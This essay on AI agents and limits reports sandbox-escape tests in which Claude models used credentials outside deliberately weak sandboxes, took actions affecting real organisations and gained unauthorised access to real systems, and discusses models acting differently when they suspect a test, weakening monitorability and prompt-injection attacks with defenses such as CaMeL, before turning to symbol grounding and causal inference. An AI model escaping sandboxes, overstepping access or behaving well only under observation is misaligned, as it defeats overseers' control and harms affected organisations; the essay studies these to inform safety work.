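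## How do current AI agents respond to limits, and what do limits cost?

In Anthropic's 2026 tests, two later Claude models crossed their limits less often than an earlier one. If intelligence weakened control, more capable agents should cross their limits more often. Anthropic put the models in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach, and deliberately left it insecure. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for the later Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

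Mythos 5.2 probably had the ability to do worse. In another of Anthropic's tests, it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, and escaping a sandbox depends largely on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was less well aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models, which is further evidence against the idea that models simply cross their limits more often as they become more capable. Something other than capability must have a large effect on how often they do so.

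### Ability and willingness

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, Anthropic's sandbox test, which gives a model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help to finish it. An agent that keeps its goal would be expected to look for a workaround in these conditions. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may mention urgency, but they never ask or authorise the model to leave. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the flawed one.

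The newer models still reached outside the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. But they used what they found without a reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Siren's sandboxes are deliberately weak, so it mostly measures whether a model is willing to cross a limit. Escaping a well-built sandbox also requires ability. If a model found a way out in 1% of its tasks and took it 39% of the time, it would escape in 0.39% of tasks. A more capable model that found a way out in 20% of its tasks and took it 3.1% of the time would escape in 0.62%, despite being far less willing. The drop from 39% to 3.1% offsets at most about a 12-fold increase in how often a model finds a way out.

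Developers can also make it harder for agents to find ways out of their limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company reviewed recent internal evaluations and found no model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling. Models did exploit mistakes people had made in setting up the sandboxes, but they didn't compromise any outside system.

Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better. According to 杨, its researchers think training on examples and tasks involving boundaries may have helped. If so, the improvement might be smaller in situations unlike those in training.

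In a more open-ended test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and gave it real internet access to help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Ignorance probably doesn't fully explain such behaviour, because Anthropic had already found, by examining the model's internal activity, that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

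In ordinary use, agents seem to cross limits much less often. Anthropic found concerning actions by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. In those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts, since that argument doesn't require an agent to have any goal beyond the one people gave it.

### Models that suspect a test

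A model might behave well in Siren because it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a narrower measure, which Anthropic based on readings of its models' internal activity. Awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, including whether the change is for better or worse.

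The overall rate of 3.1% is very weak evidence of how often Mythos 5.2 uses resources from outside the sandbox in real use, because the rate could be much higher when the model doesn't suspect a test. Suppose that it never uses outside resources when it does suspect one. If it suspects a test 43% of the time, it uses them in 5.4% of the remaining cases. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, it uses them in 78% of the remaining cases. Both percentages for suspicion come from other tests, so neither result is an estimate of the model's behavior in real use.

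Suspicion doesn't explain the improvement between models well, though. On Anthropic's measure, suspicion rose from 35% in Mythos 5.1 to 43% in Mythos 5.2. Even if suspicion always prevented unjustified use, that increase would have lowered the rate of unjustified use only from 12.7% to about 11%, but the rate fell to 1.6% or less. The newer models probably became less willing to cross limits, at least in situations like these.

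A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. If it believes it is in a simulation, it has less reason to be careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

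In its Gemini 4 Argon report, Google described a training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The result suggests that training models not to mention tests would mostly hide their suspicion that they are being tested. Hidden suspicion would add to an existing monitoring problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

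METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low. They credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own risk report.

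This judgement fits Wiener's worry better than the Siren results do. If the risk is low because models can't yet do catastrophic harm, it could rise as they become more capable, even if they also become somewhat more willing to respect limits.

### Stating the rules

One of the most effective limits in Siren was also among the easiest to add. Anthropic described the sandbox in the model's instructions, listed what was off limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. According to 杨, this reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, and newer models made such attempts in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. Anthropic also tried a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it runs. With all three measures together, unjustified use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

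An agent needs almost no extra computation to process a few sentences of instructions. But when it stops and reports, its task is unfinished, and somebody has to read the report and decide what to do. The extra work and delay depend on how often the agent stops when it could properly have continued.

### Restricting what an agent does with untrusted data

An agent can also cross a limit because someone has tricked it. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that limits the damage such instructions can do.

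Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. An ordinary agent reads the notes before deciding what to do, so anyone who can edit the notes can influence its plan. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, and send the email. The other reads the notes and supplies the address and name, but can't use tools.

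Separate software runs the program and tracks where each detail came from. Before sending the email, it checks a security policy, which might allow a confidential document to go only to people who already have access to it. An attacker who edits the notes can change the address but can't add a step to the program, and the policy may still stop the email.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended system solved 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text as the undefended system. This alignment tax is limited, and many companies would probably accept it to protect confidential data.

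CaMeL makes some tasks impossible. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever the latest email from the boss says, the planning model can't write the right program because it isn't allowed to read the email. More computing power wouldn't help. CaMeL is designed to control actions, but it does so partly by limiting what the planning model may know, so in this case it also controls thought.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) loosens that restriction by letting the planner choose to look at untrusted data. The system then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted too, and may block it from taking consequential actions. For example, the agent could read and summarise the boss's email, but would need permission before making a payment the email asked for.

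Planning without looking reduces an agent's performance much more when the agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could still try to steer the agent down the wrong branch, so the design needed further protection.

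### When blocking actions helps an agent learn

Some limits on action improve performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) placed a program called a *shield* between a learning agent and its environment. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to a state from which the agent can't be sure of staying safe.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it the same, and it then moves forward by its new speed in metres. A car that has just moved at speed v needs (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop. At speed 4 it needs 6 metres, so it must be more than 6 metres from the wall to avoid hitting it.

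If the car is 10 metres from the wall at speed 4 and keeps its speed for one more step, it will be 6 metres away and will hit the wall however hard it then brakes. The shield therefore makes the car brake at 10 metres, but lets it keep its speed for one more step at 11. A filter that blocked only moves that hit the wall immediately would let the car continue until a crash was unavoidable.

In several of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, agents with a shield learned faster than agents without one. An agent that can't crash doesn't spend training time on crashes. However, an agent that never sees the results of its unsafe choices may not learn to avoid them, so it may still need the shield after training. Developers can add a penalty whenever the shield intervenes, but the agent then learns about the restriction, which carries the risks that Langlois and Everitt describe.

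*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) tested shields for agents that can't see everything around them. Shields could help agents learn faster and perform better at the end of training. Agents also stayed safe after the researchers switched the shield off, which is useful if a shield is stricter than necessary.

These results are a clear counterexample to the claim that every control makes an agent perform worse. To build a shield, though, people need a model of the environment that covers every relevant danger. They can write such a model for a car and a wall, but nobody has one for an agent with a command line and internet access.

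### Approval steps and permissions

Without such a model, developers often ask a person to approve an agent's actions. As agents get faster, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a task needs 20 approvals that take 6 minutes each, or two hours in all. If the agent's own work takes eight hours, waiting makes up 20% of the total. If a better agent does the same work in one hour, waiting makes up 67%, and no further improvement in the agent can bring the total below two hours.

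Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the permission requests they see, so most of the waiting doesn't change what the agent does. People who nearly always approve may also stop reading the requests. Anthropic therefore introduced auto mode, in which a model checks actions instead of the user. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

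At a 0.4% error rate, an agent that takes 200 actions has a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if errors are independent. The chance that a wrong block makes it fail the task is lower, because it can often find another permitted way to continue. Anthropic's error rates don't show how many tasks agents fail because of wrong blocks. To measure that directly, researchers would have to give an agent the same tasks with and without the checks and compare how many it finishes.

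Narrow permissions also limit how much an agent can help. Anthropic says in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result. The company accepted the risk of more damaging failures because it thought failures had become less likely.

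Better-designed filters can recover some of the loss without wider permissions. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec, and Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that's right, more than half of the earlier blocks added no safety. When a filter blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead, so the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers.

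Limits added after an accident can delay work considerably. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident with Mythos 5. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI published its account of the incident on 4 August and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

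## Does understanding require a body?

Tighter restrictions on internet access delayed UK AISI's tests, and isolation could also limit what an agent can understand. An agent that has only exchanged text may lack grounding, a connection between its words and the things they refer to. Several well-known arguments support this worry, although they are often about the lack of something other than a body.

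### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). If you had to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, you would look up a character, find a string of other characters you don't know, and look those up too. Because the dictionary has a finite number of words and defines each one using the others, any trail of definitions must eventually return to a word you have already looked up, which Harnad calls a merry-go-round.

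An English speaker might just manage to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way. Harnad thinks those scholars succeeded because they already had a first language and knew a lot about the world. He thinks someone who had to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a first language couldn't do it at all, and that a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position. Its symbols have meaning for the people who read them, like the words in a book, but not for the program.

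In Harnad's solution, only some words need a direct connection to the world. If a child can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and Harnad argues that the rest of a language can be built up in the same way.

So Harnad concluded that the symbols in a purely symbolic program have no meaning of their own. He left open whether other machines could have meaningful symbols, and suggested that neural networks could learn to recognise horses. Language models are neural networks, but one trained only on text has never seen a horse, so its symbols may still be connected only to other symbols. On this account, it mainly needs sensors. A network could learn to pick out horses from a fixed camera if somebody told it which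 animals were horses.

In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can be distinguished from a person. The usual version covers only what the machine can do with words. The harder version also covers what it can do with the things those words refer to. A system might discuss coconuts well enough to pass the usual version but be unable to find a coconut.

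### Brooks's robots

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, argued that building an intelligent system requires connecting it to the world through sensors and actuators, and that typed input and output don't count.

One of Brooks's robots, Herbert, wandered around looking for soda cans, picked them up and brought them back to where it had started. Earlier robots had built a detailed model of a room and planned a path through the model, which took so long that they worked only if almost nothing moved. Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds and looked again instead. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date.

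Brooks also argued from evolution. By his figures, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, less than a thousandth of the history of life. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move around in them. He considered the opposite interpretation, that progress sped up because symbols were the crucial invention, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols did worse than his. The robots' performance is good evidence about how to make a machine cross a room, but not much evidence about how to make one prove a theorem.

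AI has since developed in a different order from the one Brooks expected. 6.2 Astra found the new spanning-tree algorithm without first learning to walk around an office. It may know more than words, since companies often train such models on images as well as text, but it doesn't have a body. Its success is strong evidence against the claim that advanced reasoning has to be built on bodily skills, though it isn't evidence that the model would be good at physical tasks such as fetching soda cans.

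In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks gave two reasons for thinking a body is critical. The first is that designers who build a physical robot have to face every problem of the real world, whereas in a simulation they can leave out the awkward ones. This is a good reason to test robots in real rooms, but a system could be intelligent without being tested that way. The second is Harnad's problem that a chain of definitions has to stop somewhere. Brooks thought it could stop only at physical experience. He added that nothing can have meaning for an agent without "ongoing participation" in the world, which is more than Harnad's camera would provide. Brooks accepted that experience would show whether he was right.

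Brooks also distinguished having a body from being *situated*, which means responding to the world as it is now instead of to an abstract description of it. A program that trades shares is situated, because it reacts to live prices and its own trades move them, but it has no body. In *Intelligence without Robots*, his reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, and that operating systems and databases are also real environments, where experiments are much cheaper. For example, an agent can delete a file and then list the folder's contents to see the result. Most of today's AI agents work in environments like these.

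### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument about language models comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). The paper imagines two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is so good at spotting patterns that it learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

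The octopus can do this undetected as long as the conversation is small talk. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate:

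M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a person could mean by it. Understanding e means working out i. The octopus in their thought experiment sees only expressions, and they argue that no quantity of these would reveal the intents. If they are right, a model restricted to text can't do anything that requires meaning, so the restriction has an infinite alignment tax for those tasks.

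Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they told GPT-2, a 2019 model, that they were being chased by a bear and had only sticks, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" But in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller had thought the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people keep finding new things to say. That would be true only if it couldn't learn general rules, like the column method that lets a child add numbers she has never seen before.

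The claim about meaning is harder to test. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If any success can be explained this way, developers who need to know whether an isolated agent's advice about the bear will work can't use the claim about meaning to predict that, or anything else the agent will be able to do.

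The octopus is also an odd example of a mind without a body, because it has eight arms and can sense its surroundings, act on them and see the results. Its problem is that it has never come across a coconut or watched the islanders use their words.

Bender and Koller's evidence about children is similar. They cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and an experiment in which babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from television. All these children had bodies and working senses, but the television didn't respond to them. Bender and Koller think children need *joint attention*, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Children may well learn this way, but language models have learned to write fluent German without joint attention, so it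 can't be necessary for that.

Bender and Koller don't insist on a body either. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photos paired with text, or from records of which conversations succeeded. They even accept that computer code might teach a model a little about what programs do, because it includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. But they think developers would have to equip the model to recognise these tests.

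### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue for *conceptual role theory*, the view that a word's meaning comes mostly from how its concept relates to other concepts, rather than from the things the word refers to. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though nobody can point to the first and the second can't exist. Postage stamps do exist, but a country could make them out of glass, or make them bigger than a house. Something is a postage stamp roughly because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. On this view, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mostly in its relations to concepts like payment, letters and delivery. People reveal those relations whenever they write about stamps, so a model can learn them from text.

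One difficulty is that the same relations can fit the world in more than one way. Suppose a system knows only that north is opposite south, that east is opposite west, and that every other pair of directions is adjacent. These facts have the symmetry of a square, so eight ways of matching the four words to the four real directions fit equally well. The system could reason perfectly about the relations and still walk the wrong way. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the general form of this objection and conclude that at least some of the concepts must connect more directly to the world.

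But the system may not need many connections. If somebody shows it which way is east, only two of the eight arrangements remain, and if they also show it north, only one does. As in Harnad's zebra example, the relations supply most of the information. Real text contains far more relations, and many of them are asymmetric. For example, most people are right-handed, and the sun rises in the east. Such facts rule out most of the alternatives, though the system still has to connect "sun" or "hand" to something.

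Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others, and say that the most human-like understanding may require perception and action. Their position allows that isolation could make an agent's understanding poorer, but they reject the idea that without reference it has no understanding at all.

### Several kinds of grounding

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", for which Coelho Mollo and Millière find five uses. *Referential* grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents, such as the word "Paris" to the city. *Sensorimotor* grounding connects a word to sensations and movements, such as the feeling of kicking a football. *Relational* grounding connects words to other words. In *communicative* grounding, speakers make sure they understand each other, and in *epistemic* grounding, a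 system looks things up in a store of facts.

They argue that only referential grounding connects a system's representations to the world, since the other kinds connect one representation to another. They apply this even to the senses. If millions of people had implants from birth that recorded everything they saw, heard, felt and did, a network could learn to predict the recordings. Its word "football" would have rich links to sights and movements, but the network would still be learning from records that other people had produced, just as a language model does.

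Harnad could answer that a sensory image of a horse isn't just another representation, because a horse caused it. That seems right, but horses also cause people to write about horses. The chain from the horse to the text is longer and passes through people who may be mistaken or lying, so the text carries less information, and that information is less reliable. The chain to a text-only model can also be very short. If a thermometer sends the model a reading such as "21.4°C" every minute, the model receives only text, yet it is more directly connected to the room's temperature than a network that processes old films.

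A causal link isn't enough for reference, though, because smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that most philosophers who work on this also require the right kind of history. Some brain cells represent edges because evolution selected them for detecting edges, so they can be wrong, by firing when no edge is there. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that certain language models, particularly those trained on people's ratings of their answers, meet both requirements. Training a model only to predict text doesn't reward it for being right about the world, except where this helps it predict what people wrote. Once raters mark down false answers, training can favour internal states because they track the facts. How well this works must depend on whether the raters know the facts.

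"The Vector Grounding Problem" concludes that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, which means that a model's internal states can be about the world. It doesn't claim that such a model understands anything.

### A mind with no senses at all

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, goes further and asks whether something that had never sensed anything could think. His "pure thinker" has no input, output or mental images, but can judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in this, and doesn't think what we know about human minds rules it out. There is good evidence that people's concept of red depends on their senses, but much less that their concept of two does.

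A pure thinker could do arithmetic and logic, and could wonder what was causing its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp redness, pain or walking. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama the way we do, because nothing would connect it to him.

Chalmers argues that this thinker gains that connection if it can also read and write. Obama caused people to write about him, and the thinker reads what they wrote, so its word "Obama" refers to the same man as theirs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar argument to Mandelkern and Linzen, and points out that we can refer to the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano without having perceived either, because we belong to a community whose words already refer to them. On this view, a text-only model has a link to other speakers, which the dictionary learner lacks.

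Chalmers defends the possibility of pure thinkers, which can think without having senses, but says he hasn't argued that language models can think. He also considers it very likely that a human born with no senses would never develop thought. So even if pure thinkers are possible, training might not produce one. A text-trained model is a much easier case than such a human, because it starts with an enormous record of what people with senses have learned.

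Researchers still disagree. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Harnad's point to text, which it describes as ungrounded. In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes Ellie Pavlick's view that people should settle the question by studying what is inside the models. Some experiments have already found that text-trained models arrange colour words much as people arrange colours.

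### What isolation takes away

These arguments differ on whether understanding requires a body, sensors, feedback on the agent's actions, or contact with other speakers. Developers can provide some of these and withhold others.

| System | Senses its surroundings | Sees results of its actions | Exchanges messages with people | Has a body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only chatbot | No | Only in users' replies | Yes | No |
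| Coding agent in a sealed sandbox | Only the sandbox | Yes, inside the sandbox | When it gets instructions | No |
| Model that watches a camera feed and controls nothing | Yes | No | If developers allow it | No |
| Robot with no network connection | Yes | Yes | If people talk to it | Yes |

If Harnad's original account is right, developers could ground an agent's concepts at little risk by giving it cameras and microphones but no way to act on what it senses. If Chalmers is right about reference, even the chatbot has enough contact with the world to talk about most of it. Only Brooks's view puts grounding in direct conflict with limits on action, because it requires the agent to keep taking part in the world.

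It also matters when the isolation begins. Chalmers attacks the claim that a thinker must have had senses at some time. Even if that claim were true, developers could train a model with sensors, or on recordings from them, and restrict it afterwards. The model would keep its concepts, just as someone who goes blind at forty remembers what red looks like, but its knowledge would gradually fall out of date.

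Kira Miller argues for a stronger requirement in *An Eye for an 'I'* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The thesis is about agency, the ability to act intentionally towards a goal, and argues that an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the world it lives in. A program can be an agent in the world of a simple game, but its agency is as limited as the game. Miller thinks some AI models are already low-level agents, and that giving them bodies could make them much more capable and help them learn from less data.

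Miller gives the example of a program that had learned the video game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to hit a ball. When researchers moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, the program struggled, while people adapted almost immediately. Miller suggests that people adapt easily because they use the same hands and eyes for every task, so little changes for them. That is plausible, but a keyboard or command line could play a similar role for a software agent, which uses the same few commands whether it is fixing a website or analysing data.

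If Miller is right, isolation makes a system less of an agent, and a cautious developer may want that. The developer would lose what the system could have learned by exploring, but a system with little agency would have less reason to look for ways around its limits.

### A body as a restraint

*Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that having a body makes an agent safer. A person who wants to move a cup has to send signals along nerves, contract muscles and overcome the cup's inertia. The body also limits experience to one place at a time. The post suggests that an intelligence spread across a network would have none of these limits, and that AI developers may be removing a natural safeguard by making their systems less dependent on particular hardware.

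The post is openly speculative, but its point about speed is sound. A robot that takes five seconds to move an object can move at most 720 an hour, which a person could watch, while a program that issues 100 commands a second issues 360,000 an hour. A slow body would therefore ease Wiener's worry about machines that act too fast for people to keep up.

But a body restrains an agent only if the agent has no faster way to act. A robot with an internet connection can send messages as quickly as any program, and developers can run the same model in thousands of robots at once. A body also lets an agent do direct physical harm, which a chatbot can't do. An agent with only words may still have a great deal of influence, as Wiener's Greek philosopher did over his master.

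A body's slowness, which makes it useful for control, would also slow learning. According to Miller, the Go program AlphaGo studied more than 160,000 stored games and then played millions against versions of itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could have played no more than 50,000 in his life. At two hours a game, a million games would take a single robot 228 years of continuous play. An agent that had to learn everything through one body would therefore need to learn from far fewer examples than AlphaGo did. Miller hopes that having a body would itself make this possible, but Lee's example can't show that, because Lee also had a human brain.

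## What can be learned about the world without acting in it?

A robot that learns by acting can gather experience only as fast as its body can move, while an agent that only watches could study millions of recordings at once. But there are many questions about cause and effect that the watching agent couldn't answer, however many recordings it studied.

### Two lights on a box

Suppose a sealed box has two lights, X and Y. Every second they are either both on or both off, half the time each. A hidden coin might control both lights, or it might control only X, with a wire from X that switches Y. Someone who watches the box for a year will see the same thing either way.

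Someone who can force X on will soon learn which box it is. If the coin controls both lights, Y keeps following the coin and is on half the time. If there is a wire, Y comes on every time. Writing 1 for "on", P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1 for both boxes, but

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 with the shared coin

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 with the wire

where do(X = 1) means that somebody sets X to 1 instead of finding it there. With the shared coin, Y would come on ten times out of ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so ten trials usually settle the question.

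Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that this problem is general. They built on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions into three layers: what we would see, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if we had done something else. Under their *causal hierarchy theorem*, complete knowledge of one layer almost never settles every question in the layer above. "Almost never" means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

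Observations alone never fully determine the effects of actions. If one variable affects another, a different system with a single hidden cause would produce the same observations, as in the shared coin example. If no variable affects any other, a different system could contain an effect that leaves no trace in the observations. For example, a drug might cure a disease, but the observations wouldn't show it if no patient ever took the drug.

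An agent that mistakes one system for another could do harm. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the survival rate was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who didn't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The doctors had been good at choosing the patients it would help. An agent that knew only who took the drug and who survived might recommend it for everyone.

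Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power would correct this mistake. For an agent that has only observations, a ban on acting therefore has an infinite alignment tax on some questions. But if the agent also knows that nothing hidden affects both lights and that Y can't affect X, it can infer the wire. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule out causal inference, much of which consists of combining observations with assumptions like these. Some assumption is nearly always necessary, though. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a set of systems that is negligible in a topological sense.

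Some questions about the world can't be answered even by acting in it. Suppose researchers randomly choose which patients get a drug, and half of each group survives. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took the drug and died would have died without it in the first case, but lived in the second. No experiment can tell which case is true, even one run by an agent with a body, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

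### Learning from other people's experiments

Someone who reads an experimenter's notes can learn what the experiment showed without running it. If the experimenter wrote "I forced X on ten times, and Y came on every time", the reader learns what the experimenter learned. Human text contains many such records, including scientific papers, recipes and accounts of how somebody fixed a program. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the data in a paper are still experimental, not merely observational, for someone who only reads it.

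They also tested whether an agent could learn from such records how to experiment for itself. The agent studied recordings of an expert working with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used what it found to raise one variable as far as possible. The agent learned only to imitate the expert's choices and never acted during training.

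In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the agent act in systems where D was the main influence on E. It set the variables in turn, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as relying on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination before.

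Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, did something similar. It had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The researchers gave it four worked examples that covered two of these features, then tested it on the third. It could solve the new puzzles only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

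Explanations can even resolve cases like the two boxes. In another of the experiments, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, and when the researchers later separated the features, those agents chose by shape. If data contained only observations, Pearl would be right that a system that only fits its data can't get beyond associations, whatever its objective. But data can also include a sentence that identifies which box is on the table.

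These experiments used small systems without feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies. The trained agent had learned from recordings how to find out what causes what, but during the test it still had to act on a new system to find its causal links. If developers train an agent on text and then isolate it, it may know which experiment to run but be unable to run it.

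### Why a capable agent needs a model of the world

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show that, under certain conditions, an agent needs causal knowledge to act well and can't rely on habit alone.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in many different ways must have learned an approximate causal model. Suppose an agent is told that X is now forced on, and is offered a ticket for 75 cents that pays a dollar if Y is on. The ticket is worth 50 cents with the shared coin and a dollar with the wire. An agent that reliably makes the right choice must have information about which box it faces, even if nobody taught it about causes. The proof extends this idea to many combinations of changes, and reconstructs the whole causal model from the points at which the agent's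 best choice switches.

The theorem also supports the case against isolating an agent, because an agent can't learn a model that its training data don't determine. An agent that has only watched the lights can't reliably make the right choice about the ticket, no matter how its developers train it.

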